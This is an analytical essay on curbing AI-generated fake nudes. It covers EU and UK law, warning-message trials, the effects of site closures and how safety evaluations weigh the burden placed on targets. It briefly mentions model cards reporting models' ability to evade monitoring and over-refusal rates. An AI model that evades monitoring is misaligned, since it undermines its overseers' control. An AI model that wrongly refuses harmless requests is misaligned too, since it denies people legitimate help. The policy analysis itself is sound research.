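Once someone has posted a picture, the platform is the only company that can still stop it from spreading. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, explain that hash matching suited child abuse material because a relatively limited set of images used to circulate repeatedly. Harassment is more varied and scattered, so platforms mostly rely on classifiers and users' reports instead. Generative AI could make child abuse material harder to match too, by producing large numbers of unique images.

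A classifier can detect a new nude picture, but on a platform like X that allows consensual ones, it would have to look for other signs as well. The platform could hold back a nude picture that appears to be AI-generated and resembles a real person until the uploader shows that that person consented.

New European rules may help with one of those signs. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that, since 2 December 2026, providers whose generative AI systems were on the EU market before August have had to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Nudification companies are the least likely to comply, so a missing mark would prove nothing.

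### The European ban on nudification systems

The EU's ban on nudification systems took effect on the same day (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). It forbids companies to put AI systems on the market that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A target doesn't need to complain, or even know that a picture of her exists, for the ban to apply.

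Under the rules Jarovsky quotes, a provider breaks the ban in two situations. The first is if the system is intended to make such material. The second is if making it is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that comes to light. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. People who use a system break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making such material.

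This is close to Calabresi's principle. A company whose product makes fake nudes easy has to prevent them, whoever types the request. But the wording may leave two gaps. A LoRA file changes how a model behaves, yet adding one takes minutes, so it is debatable whether this counts as a significant technical modification. If it does, the maker of an open model may not be responsible for what users add. The ban also refers to intimate parts and explicit activities, so it probably doesn't cover many of the bikini pictures that Grok users made.

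Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would therefore pay at most €140,000, which its owner might treat as a business expense. The fines should worry a large AI company much more, so the ban may work better on general-purpose image generators than on the nudification apps it is named after. Whether authorities can get those apps taken offline will matter more than the fines.

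It is too early to measure the effect. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, one day after the deadline, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU. This shows only that most of the operators had not left voluntarily.

### British duties

Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms and search engines to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent, and to take proportionate steps to reduce it. A platform can therefore break the law even if no target has reported anything. Ofcom can fine it up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

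Ofcom's guidance on the safety of women and girls, published in November 2025, goes further and recommends that companies test new features for possible abuse before launch, choose safer default settings and use hash matching for intimate images. If X had followed the first two recommendations with its "Edit Image" button, users would not have needed to look for an opt-out. The guidance also recommends tools for blocking many accounts at once, which save targets time but still leave them to do the blocking. The guidance is voluntary, but companies must meet the Act's duties.

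The Act was written mainly for services where users encounter one another's content, so it is a poor fit for an app that makes a picture for a single customer. In December 2025 the British government announced a ban on creating or supplying nudification tools. Medeiros and colleagues argue that laws against making the images do not deter the people who distribute models and instructions. A supply offence could cover some of them, depending on whether a LoRA file or a tutorial counts as a tool.

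There is little evidence yet that these duties have reduced abuse, and the most prominent test, Ofcom's investigation of X, is still open.

### Measuring the fall in Grok's output

X's restrictions on Grok in January 2026 are the best opportunity to measure the effect of a change by one company. Fewer images appeared on X afterwards, but there seems to be no published count from after the restrictions that uses the same method as the earlier counts, so the size of the fall is unknown.

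A useful count would need both the share of images that are sexualised and the total number of images. If the share dropped from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's 65 per cent to 5 per cent, and the total from 4.6 million to 1 million over an equally long period, the share would have fallen by 92 per cent but the number of sexualised images by 98 per cent. Researchers would also need to test Grok's website and app directly, because a count of posts on X leaves out images that people make on the website or app and send privately.

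## Deterring and stopping perpetrators

Safeguards in a model or on a platform make abuse harder to carry out, but an abuser they stop can try another tool or site. Deterrence is meant to make him decide against the abuse. Suppose he goes ahead when what he gets from it, b, is greater than the chance he sees of a penalty, p, multiplied by how much the penalty would hurt him, s. Longer sentences raise s, arrests and warnings raise p, and a prompt that gives him time to calm down can lower b.

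These measures differ widely in how much work they leave to the target. A warning can appear on the abuser's screen without her knowing, while a prosecution usually starts with her complaint and may require her to testify.

### A prompt before posting

In early 2021 Twitter, now X, tested whether asking people to reconsider an offensive reply would stop them from sending it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes the six-week trial, which covered 219,052 users who had written a reply in English that an algorithm scored as offensive. A randomly chosen half saw a prompt, at most twice a day, that let them edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway.

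Users in the prompted half sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4 per cent fewer than the 6.20 in the other half. Both halves sent about the same number of replies overall, so the prompt does not seem to have discouraged users from replying.

People sent 69 per cent of the prompted replies unchanged, cancelled 9 per cent and revised 22 per cent. In a sample of 100 revisions, 37 made the reply less offensive, 18 only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks, and three made the reply worse. Outside annotators judged about a third of the revised replies inoffensive, so cancelling and revising together removed about 16 per cent of the prompted replies, or 0.3 per user. Prompted users also wrote about 0.1 fewer replies each that qualified for a prompt. These two effects account for the difference of 0.4 between the two halves.

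Users cancelled 11 per cent of replies at their first prompt and fewer at each later one. Katsaros and colleagues, who all worked for Twitter at the time, found that the most frequent offenders reacted to their first prompt much like everyone else, so even persistent abusers may respond to a message they have not seen before.

A prompt to reconsider would probably do less against fake nudes than against angry replies. An angry reply takes seconds to write, but someone making a fake nude has already had time to reconsider while choosing a photograph, uploading it and waiting for the result. A prompt may still stop a teenager who thinks of the picture as a joke. A mistaken prompt also does little harm, because a user whose reply was harmless can still post it with one more click, while a filter would have removed it.

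### Warnings before an upload

The experiment closest to image abuse used a trap. Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, ran a fitness website aimed at young Australian men. It carried advertisements for an invented pornography site that offered free access to anyone who uploaded his own sexual picture of a woman. The researchers randomly assigned the 528 visitors who clicked to one of three conditions:

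| What the visitor saw | Tried to enter the site |
|---|---|
| No warning | 60% |
| A text warning | 43% |
| The same text with an animation of a man's arrest | 38% |

If the groups were of similar size, the five-point difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance, but the difference between either warning and no warning could not. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention programmes, classes such warnings as "Effective". Its rating also covers messages shown to people trying to view "barely legal" pornography.

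The result may not hold for pictures of adults, because the warning stated that it is a crime to share sexual images of people who look under 18. A man with a picture of his 30-year-old former partner could have read it and thought it did not apply to him. The experiment also measured attempts to enter the site, and nobody reached the point of uploading a picture.

### Warnings on searches for child abuse material

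The largest trials concern people who search for sexual images of children. From February 2021, Pornhub showed British users a warning when they entered suspect search terms. In March 2022 it added a chatbot that referred them to Stop It Now, an anonymous service run by a British charity, the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, report that users saw only one warning in almost 82 per cent of the 2.18 million sessions in which a warning appeared.

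The evaluation doesn't show that the warning stopped four in five people. One person can have several sessions, and some of the search terms, such as "young teen", were ambiguous. Many people who typed such a phrase once might not have repeated it even without a warning. The evaluation has no data from before the warnings began, so it can't show how many.

Pornhub switched the chatbot off for four weeks in the summer of 2023, which allows a better comparison. Warnings appeared on 0.080 per cent of searches in July 2022, with the chatbot, and on 0.088 per cent in July 2023, without it, an increase of 9 per cent. That is consistent with a small deterrent effect, but the months are a year apart and Pornhub had changed the warning's wording twice in between. Very few users accepted the offer of help. About 2.8 million displays of the chatbot led to 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, and Scanlan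 and colleagues linked 68 calls or chats to the project.

Google changed its warning on searches for child sexual abuse material in February 2025. The old version mainly told people where to report the material, and the new one stressed the consequences of searching for it and offered confidential help. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared nine countries that got the new warning with five that had no warning, using a difference-in-differences design. The share of sessions in which someone searched for such material again fell by 3.8 percentage points relative to the comparison countries (95 per cent confidence interval 2.6 to 5.0). Users clicked on a source of help in 0.73 per cent of sessions.

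The 3.8 points measure the effect of replacing one warning with another, so the effect of having a warning at all could be larger. News stories also distorted the comparison. After a former Danish politician was arrested in March 2025, many Danes made a single search that resembled a search for abuse material, and for two weeks this made it look as if people in the comparison countries were being deterred too. Three of the researchers work for Google, which supplied the data.

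Threats of arrest are less convincing to people who are hard to trace. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight messages and a neutral one on Ahmia, a search engine for the anonymous Tor network. More than three million searches triggered a warning in 140 days. All eight messages led to more clicks on a self-help programme than the neutral one, and those about harm to children led to the most. Clicks rose from 8.73 per cent of warnings before the campaign to 15.67 per cent during it. Part of that rise may come from the new layout, which put the link to the programme first, but the layout can't explain the differences between messages.

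Such warnings are now common. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation's *Project Intercept Impact Report* (2026) records warnings in 131 countries and nearly 700,000 clicks through to help. Clicks measure interest in help, though, not offences prevented.

### Warnings on searches for intimate images of adults

*Think Twice Before You Search* (Rao and Thakur, 2025) examines whether search engines and social media could use similar messages against NCII, real or synthetic. Rao and Thakur regard searching for such images as a possible path to sharing or making them, and note that researchers have paid it little attention. The study grew out of a working group of technology companies, survivors' organisations and digital rights experts, according to the Center for Democracy & Technology's *November U.S. Newsletter* (2025). These warnings do not seem to have had a field trial on the scale of those at Google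 or Pornhub.

The results for child abuse material may not transfer to fake nudes of adults. Looking for sexual images of children is a serious crime in most countries, but looking at a fake nude of an adult is usually legal, so an honest warning can't threaten the viewer with prison. The Ahmia results suggest that a message about the harm to the woman pictured might work better.

Suspect searches are also harder to recognise. Someone who types an actress's name and "nude" may want a scene from a film, and a target looking for fakes of herself types the same words as a man who wants to see them. The page should offer targets help with removal. Google's new warning includes services for victims as well as for people worried about their own behaviour, and a target who sees it by mistake is delayed only briefly.

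### Account suspensions

Suspending an account cuts an abuser off from his followers, but it deters him only if he expects it and the account is hard to replace. Harlan and Jo found that most platforms do not make clear what consequences, if any, perpetrators face. In the Michigan audit, X suspended accounts only when the reports alleged copyright infringement, so the penalty depended on which form the target chose.

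Suspending accounts could prevent much of the abuse if a few people produce a large share of it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people on 4chan's "Adult Requests" board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. The most prolific producer made 780 of them, about 3 per cent. A small group of active producers also attracted new requests and taught other people how to make such pictures, so removing them might prevent far more than their own output. But 4chan users post anonymously, so the site has no accounts to suspend. About 56 per cent of the items depicted people who were not celebrities, and few of those people are likely to know that the pictures exist.

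### How a synthetic control works

Closing a site affects all its producers at once. The best evidence on what happens next comes from the closure of MrDeepFakes, a deepfake site, on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University examined whether posting on three other sites rose or fell afterwards. They named 4chan but called the others Website A and Website B to avoid sending them visitors.

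To estimate what would have happened without the two events, they used a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of unaffected forums. Let Yₜ be the number of posts in the deepfake forum in week t, and Xⱼₜ the number in comparison forum j. The method finds weights wⱼ, none negative and adding up to 1, that make the mix follow the deepfake forum as closely as possible before the event. The estimated effect in each later week is

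Yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₜ.

Suppose a deepfake forum had 100, 110 and 120 posts in three successive weeks. One comparison forum had 80, 90 and 100, and another had 140, 150 and 160. Two thirds of the first comparison forum's count plus one third of the second's gives exactly 100, 110 and 120. If the comparison forums have 110 and 170 posts in the week after the event, the same weights give an expected count of 130 for the deepfake forum. If it has 180 posts that week, it has 50 more posts than expected.

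A gap can also appear by chance, so the researchers ran a placebo test. They treated each comparison forum in turn as the affected one and repeated the calculation. For every forum, they divided the average squared error after the event by the average squared error before it. If the deepfake forum has the highest ratio among N forums, the p-value is 1/N. With ten forums, the p-value can't be lower than 0.10, however large the effect.

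### What happened after MrDeepFakes closed

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro collected weekly figures from November 2024 to the end of September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote. The comparison forums were other pornographic sections of the same sites.

| Site and category | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank in placebo test | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
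| Website A, deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The gap in posts was about half of the forum's average over the year on Website A, a third on 4chan and slightly more than a tenth in Website B's "AI-generated" category. Posts in Website B's other two categories did not change significantly.

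The researchers labelled 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board and found that 86.1 per cent asked for fake sexual images. Posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates. The figure of 3,294 includes replies, so the number of additional requests must be smaller.

The evidence from Website B is weaker than it looks. Its "AI-generated" label can include pictures of people who do not exist. The "Fakes" label, for pictures altered to look like someone else, is much closer to the abuse in question, and posts under it rose no faster than expected. The researchers also acknowledge that users may have relabelled their posts.

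### Displacement or growth

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events mainly moved abuse to other sites, an effect known as displacement. The figures are good evidence that posting on these sites did not fall, but it is less certain that the events caused the rise.

The vote and the closure were only a week apart, and they could have had opposite effects. News of the law may have frightened some people away while the closure drove others to new sites, and the study would measure only the net effect. Posting on Website A began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, too early for either event to have started the rise. A British deadline for platforms to assess their risks fell on 16 March, and when the researchers used that as the event date instead, the gap grew slightly, to 763 posts a week. An incident had taken all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April, so part of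 what followed there may have been recovery from the outage.

The comparison forums are another problem, because they contained mostly ordinary pornography. If image and video generators improved that spring, AI-made posts would have outgrown the other categories even without a new law or a closure. MrDeepFakes' former users are also unlikely to explain the whole increase. That site had 48,734 posts in its seven years, or about 134 a week, and Website A's additional 737 posts a week are more than five times that. The comparison is rough, because a post on MrDeepFakes was often a video that took skill to make.

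The study also does not cover enforcement. It ended almost eight months before platforms had to comply with the removal duty, and the researchers found no sign that the three sites were taking pictures down. It therefore shows how people reacted to the news of a law, and they might react differently to arrests.

To measure displacement properly, researchers would also have to follow users from the closed site. If a closure removes 500 posts a week and 300 reappear elsewhere, 60 per cent are displaced and the other 200 are gone. The displaced posts create new work for a target, who has to search again and may find that the new site, like Website A, ignores removal requests.

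### Bans that reduced abuse

Other closures have had better results. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite studies that found less activity and toxicity on Reddit after it banned several hateful forums in 2015, and on Twitter after it removed individual accounts. They also cite research that found many banned communities stayed active after moving elsewhere, often where fewer outsiders could see them.

Both results can be true. A mainstream platform has many casual users who will not move for the sake of one forum, but members of a site devoted to deepfakes have more reason to look for a replacement. MrDeepFakes itself opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfake forum. Similarly, after two American laws against sex trafficking led two large sex-advertising sites to close in 2018, offshore sites gained advertisements and visits within months.

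A mainstream platform's ban is worthwhile even if some abuse moves elsewhere, because a fake nude does more damage where a woman's colleagues might see it than on an obscure forum. Closing a site that was already obscure has less benefit.

### What the criminal law covers

The Take It Down Act, best known for its 48-hour removal duty, also made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI fakes. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. In England and Wales, making such images is also a crime, even if they are never shared.

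| Conduct involving a fake nude of an adult | Take It Down Act | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Making it | Not covered | Offence since February 2026 |
| Asking someone else to make it | Not covered | Offence since February 2026 |
| Sharing it | Offence since May 2025 | Offence since January 2024 |
| Threatening to share it | Offence since May 2025 | Offence since January 2024 |

All American states have a law against distributing intimate images without consent, and some also punish making or requesting fake ones, according to the Family Online Safety Institute's *The Girls are Online* (2026).

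The British offences fit what happens on forums like 4chan, where one person asks for a picture and a stranger makes it. But a picture on someone's own computer is hard to discover. The police may find it only when they search the device for another reason.

By May 2026, a year after the Take It Down Act became law, FOSI had counted one conviction under it. Federal cases take time, and the count excludes convictions under state laws. But if only 1,000 people had broken the federal law, the chance of conviction would have been one in a thousand. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, so hiring more investigators would probably deter more people than lengthening prison terms.

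A prosecution is also hard on the target. She has to keep evidence, describe the pictures to investigators and perhaps testify that she never consented. The police officers she deals with first may suggest that she should have stayed offline. The wording of the offence affects how much she has to reveal. For images of adults, American prosecutors must prove that the abuser intended harm or caused it, so her distress, her therapy or the job she lost can become evidence. The basic British sharing offence requires no proof of motive or harm. Her work partly benefits other people, since a conviction may stop the abuser from targeting someone else and may deter other abusers.

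### Suing users and toolmakers

In a civil case, the target decides whether to sue, and she has to meet a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor would in a criminal case. Since 2022, American federal law has let people sue someone who discloses their intimate images without consent and claim $150,000 plus legal costs. Congress wrote that law for real images, so it is unclear whether it covers AI fakes. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims sue over fakes, failed in Congress in 2024. In Britain, a target can sue for harassment or misuse of private information.

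However, she first needs to know whom to sue. If he used a false name, her lawyer usually has to ask a court to order the platform to disclose what it knows about the account, which may be only an email address and an IP address. She then has to pay for the case, often for months, and may have to ask the court to keep her name out of the record. If she wins against a 17-year-old classmate, he may have no money to pay her. Lawsuits therefore deter teenagers and anonymous strangers less than they deter people with savings and a reputation to lose.

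A company that sells or hosts the tool is easier to find than the person who used it, and more likely to be able to pay. The plaintiffs from Wisconsin and Tennessee who are suing xAI over Grok will have to overcome its argument that users made the pictures. If they succeed, the threat of damages could lead xAI to change a product that millions of people use. But the operators of dedicated nudification sites can hide behind foreign companies, and a judgment against such a company may be worth little.

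Public authorities can spare targets most of this burden. When San Francisco's city attorney shut down ten nudification websites, the sites' customers could still move to others, but no victim had to find the owners, hire a lawyer or put her name on the claim.

### Identity checks

Many of these measures fail because nobody knows who the abuser is. If platforms verified every user's identity, a court could obtain his name quickly, and the target wouldn't have to file a criminal complaint just to learn whom to sue. Knowing that the platform had his name might also deter him.

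But everyone else would have to hand over their documents too. Suppose one user in 1,000 harasses people, and 20 in 1,000 use a pseudonym because they fear someone, such as a violent former partner or a hostile government. The platform would then hold the real names of 20 vulnerable people for every abuser. Hackers could steal those names, or the platform could be careless with them, as X was with the home addresses in copyright reports. The safeguard would silence some users, who would leave rather than take that risk.

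From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the data of about 35 million users of two popular services, and the Constitutional Court struck down the rule the following year.

The deterrent effect is also doubtful. According to Ashley St. Clair, paid verification did not deter many of the Grok users who targeted her, so some men apparently don't expect anyone to take action against them even when they can be identified. Forums devoted to deepfakes have no reason to introduce identity checks, so the strictest rules would apply on the platforms that targets use for work and to keep in touch with friends.

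A narrower check would verify the identities of only those users who want to upload nude pictures or make sexual edits of a real photograph, and let everyone else stay pseudonymous. Most of the remaining burden would fall on sex workers who publish their own pictures, many of whom have good reason to hide their names. A platform could also keep a reported account's connection records long enough for a court to request them. This would not require anyone to show a passport, but an abuser who hides his internet address could still escape.

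## Counting who pays in a safety evaluation

To choose between safeguards, a company or regulator needs to know how much abuse each one prevents and how much work it leaves to each group. AI companies publish safety evaluations of their models, known as system cards or model cards. These cover harmful output in detail and refusals in less detail, but they rarely measure the burden a safeguard places on the people it protects.

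### What system cards report

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) covers an image generator that can edit photographs. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index already lists a successor for version 2.6.) OpenAI acknowledges that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing sexual deepfakes. To test the safeguards, it wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and counted how often the model made a harmless picture, how often the filters blocked a harmful one, and how often a harmful one reached the user.

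In tests for sexual content, harmful pictures reached the user 0.52 per cent of the time with Sunburst, one of the two new models, and 2.07 per cent of the time with the previous version. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts in which Sunburst let one harmful picture through and the previous version let through four. One failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to nearly 3 per cent, and OpenAI notes that none of the differences in harmful pictures shown is statistically significant.

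Since every prompt asked for something forbidden, the test can't show how often the filters refuse harmless requests. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. If the filters wrongly refused even one harmless request in 1,000, that would be about 4 million refusals a week.

The results also aren't broken down by who appears in the pictures. OpenAI put compromising depictions of real people in a category called "Other", together with religious satire and attempts to get around the filters. The card therefore doesn't show whether a fake nude of a real woman is easier to get than a sexual picture of an invented woman.

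Cards for chatbots usually cover wrongful refusals as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares how safely the model handles harmful requests with how helpfully it answers legitimate ones, and reports that it improved on earlier models at both. Anthropic, which uses a similar pair of rates, reported very low over-refusal for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 and later described the rates for Claude Opus 5 as among the lowest of any recent model. Google's November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro gave changes since the previous model instead of the rates themselves. All three companies have released newer models since.

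Looking at both rates together is sensible because a company can easily improve one by letting the other get worse. But both are averages, so they can improve while a small group, such as survivors of abuse, gets more wrongful refusals than before.

A safety evaluation may report only one harassment score per model. OpenAI's December 2025 card for GPT-5.2 gave the "instant" version 0.770 on difficult harassment prompts, down from 0.836 for its predecessor, and the "thinking" version 0.859, up from 0.749. The score is the share of prompts that did not lead to forbidden output, so readers can't tell from it whom the forbidden output attacked.

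Some safety evaluations report results by group, but these are groups of users. The GPT-6 Astra card, for instance, has separate tests for people under 18 in six categories, including sexual content and self-harm. A woman shown in a fake nude may never have used the model that made it, so tests grouped by user would miss her.

Harassment is also a low priority next to the other risks in these documents. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the seven highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which include cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and the model's ability to evade monitoring. None concerns harassment, although the card has a later chapter on model safety. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second *International AI Safety Report* to risks at the frontier of AI capability, leaving out bias and privacy, which the first had covered. Putting the most catastrophic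 risks first is reasonable, but someone else then has to count the burden on targets of harassment.

### A card for a safeguard

In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a safeguard, a classifier that detects child sexual abuse material. The card includes a section on the classifier's performance across demographic groups. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* had called for this kind of information, including whether gender and skin tone affect how much abuse a classifier misses. Without it, moderation teams set the wrong thresholds and send reviewers to the wrong cases. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) welcome the card in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* and describe such openness as rare in this field.

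OpenAI also estimated how much work the classifier creates for reviewers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the classifier should flag 48 per cent fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, reviewers would now look at 520 to find roughly 100. A company that can estimate how many images its reviewers must look at could also estimate how often a target has to look at images of her own abuse before a platform removes them.

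### What European law asks for

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess every year whether their services create systemic risks, including risks of gender-based violence. They must also reduce those risks, with particular attention to how their measures affect fundamental rights. Read literally, the second duty covers burden shifting, because a safeguard that makes women post less affects their freedom of expression.

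The published assessments mostly describe risks and countermeasures in words, often with a rating for the remaining risk, so an outsider can seldom tell how much a countermeasure helped or whom it inconvenienced. Vergnolle noted that X's three assessments did not cover Grok.

The Act's separate transparency reports contain more numbers. Platforms must publish how many notices they receive, their median time to act on them, and error rates for their automated moderation. The largest platforms must give the error rates for each official EU language, which is a kind of breakdown by group. But the time to act is measured from when a notice arrives. If a woman spends nine hours finding copies of a picture and the platform deletes them within an hour of her notice, the report leaves out her nine hours.

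### Learning, compliance and psychological costs

Researchers in public administration have long studied a similar problem. In *Administrative Burden*, Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan (2018) examine the burdens citizens face when they vote or claim benefits in the United States, and divide them into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, fees and waiting. Psychological costs include stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's affairs.

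All three apply to removal requests. Ms Hale, the teacher in the invented case, has to learn that a removal law exists, file her requests and look at the picture again. A timer would measure the filing well, the learning less well, and the distress of seeing the picture hardly at all, so an evaluation that records only hours leaves out much of her burden.

Herd and Moynihan stress that burdens strongly affect whether people get what they are entitled to, and that governments choose who bears them. American retirees can claim Social Security with relatively little paperwork because the government has recorded their earnings throughout their working lives. A platform that searches for copies of a reported picture similarly spares the target from having to find them.

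Counting only hours is misleading when some people give up. Suppose 1,000 targets need a picture removed. One form takes three hours and 600 people finish it, while another takes two hours and 950 finish. If the rest give up immediately, people spend 1,800 hours in total on the first form and 1,900 on the second. The worse form has the lower total because 400 people gave up, so an evaluation also needs to report how many people finish.

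### Weights in public policy

Governments have a method for counting a cost more heavily when it falls on some people than on others. The British Treasury's Green Book, its guide to appraising public spending, includes distributional weights based on income. The idea is that an extra pound does more for a poor household than for a rich one. In the 2022 edition, the weight for a group is

(median income / the group's income)^1.3.

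A household with half the median income gets a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46, so £100 for that household counts as £246. A household with twice the median income gets a weight of about 0.41.

The United States briefly adopted a similar approach. Circular A-4 is the guidance federal agencies use to analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. Under the 2003 version, agencies should describe who gains and who loses, separately from the totals. A November 2023 revision also let them use income weights, with an exponent of 1.4. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the revision withdrawn and restored the 2003 version.

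### A formula for a safeguard

The same approach can be used for safeguards against harassment. Let the value of a safeguard be

V = Σ w_g × n_g × (h_g − c_g).

The sum runs over groups of people, such as current targets, people who expect abuse, and everyone else. For each group g:

- w_g is the weight, or how much one unit of gain or loss to a member of the group counts.
- n_g is the number of people in the group.
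- h_g is the average harm that the safeguard spares each of them, after subtracting abuse that merely moves elsewhere.
- c_g is the average cost that the safeguard imposes on each of them.

Harm and cost must be measured in the same unit, such as hours or pounds. A plain total is the special case where every weight is 1.

Suppose a platform has a million users and can afford only one of two safeguards. The first is a tool that people can use to find and report fakes of themselves. The second is a consent check for anyone who edits a photograph of a person. Both prevent the same harm to the same people.

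| Safeguard | Who bears the cost | Time per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting tool | 100,000 targets | 2 hours | 200,000 hours |
| Consent check | 900,000 other users | 15 minutes | 225,000 hours |

The plain total favours the reporting tool by 25,000 hours. If a target's hour has the weight w and everyone else's has a weight of 1, the consent check is better when

200,000 × w > 225,000, or w > 1.125.

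Someone who thinks that an hour of a target's time matters as much as 68 minutes of anyone else's should therefore choose the consent check. If the check took the other users an hour each, it would take 900,000 hours in total, and the weight on a target's time would have to exceed 4.5 to justify it. An evaluator can publish this break-even weight without choosing a weight, and readers can decide whether their own is higher or lower.

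The break-even weight also changes if the safeguards don't work equally well. If the consent check prevented less harm than the reporting tool, by the equivalent of half an hour per target, its net advantage to each target would be 1.5 hours instead of two, and the weight would have to exceed 225,000/150,000, or 1.5.

An evaluation can count the same harm twice, once in the cost, c, and again in the weight. Spending two hours searching for pictures of one's own abuse is worse than spending two hours on ordinary paperwork, and that difference belongs in c. If those two hours are as bad as three ordinary ones, the reporting tool's total cost is equivalent to 300,000 ordinary hours, and the consent check is better even at a weight of 1. The weight should reflect only the judgement that the same loss matters more when it falls on someone already worse off because of abuse.

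The averages can also hide large differences between targets. If 99,000 of them spend one hour each and 1,000 spend 101 hours each, the average is still two hours. The people who spend 101 hours are probably victims of a long campaign, and many may give up. An evaluation could treat them as a separate group, or at least publish the longest times next to the average.

### Why income is the wrong basis

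Income weights would give odd results in this example. Suppose an appraiser values each hour at the person's own wage and then applies the Green Book weight. For targets who earn half the median, an hour is worth half as much money, but that money is weighted by 2.46, so the hour counts about 1.23 times as much as a median earner's. For targets who earn twice the median, an hour counts about 0.81 times as much (2 × 0.41).

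If the other users earn the median, the consent check would be better for poor targets and the reporting tool would be better for well-paid ones. But members of parliament, who appear on deepfake sites and usually earn well above the median, may lose as much from a fake nude as anyone else, because their salaries don't make it easier for them to speak in public afterwards.

Income weights suit financial costs reasonably well, because a lawyer's fee or a day of unpaid leave hurts a cleaner more than a member of parliament. They don't suit fear, exposure or lost speech. Income also changes too slowly to track who is at risk, since a person can become a target in an afternoon.

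It would be better to base the weights on how much abuse someone has already suffered or can expect, because that abuse makes a further burden hard to bear. Nobody has estimated such weights. Economists derived the income weights from decades of research on how people's wellbeing and choices vary with income, and no comparable research exists on targets of harassment. Any particular number would therefore be a moral judgement, which is another reason to publish break-even weights.

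### Five measures

An evaluation can't fill in the formula without data. Five measures would cover most of what it needs:

| Measure | What to calculate | Where the data could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented without action by the target | Fakes stopped before anyone reports them, as a share of all fakes | Company logs, and outside audits with pictures of invented people |
| Steps and hours to protection | Typical and longest times, and the share of people who finish | Timed tests with volunteers, and records of real requests |
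| Participation kept | Posting and audience with the safeguard, relative to similar people without it | Random assignment, or a staged introduction by region |
| Wrongful blocks by group | Share of each group's harmless posts or requests that the safeguard blocks | Separate samples for each group, labelled by its members |
| Abuse displaced | Share of the abuse stopped in one place that reappears in another | Regular counts on a fixed list of other sites and tools |

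The first measure depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose auditors post 200 fakes of invented women. The platform's filter stops 120, reports lead to the removal of another 60, and 20 stay up. The filter therefore stopped 60 per cent of the fakes. If the platform divided by only the 180 fakes it eventually stopped, it could claim 67 per cent. If it then abolished its reporting form, it could claim 100 per cent, although 80 fakes would stay online. A card should therefore give the shares of fakes stopped automatically, removed after a report, and left up.

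Steps and hours are the easiest to measure. A company could ask 30 volunteers to protect an account or report a test picture, and record how long they take and where they give up. Real targets would take longer, because they are frightened and may have dozens of copies to report, but the volunteers' times would be good enough to compare two versions of a form.

Participation takes longer to measure because researchers have to follow people for months. Ms Hale posted nine lessons a month with her school's advice and would have posted twelve without it, so she kept 75 per cent of her participation. A study with the four groups described earlier would also show how much other teachers kept.

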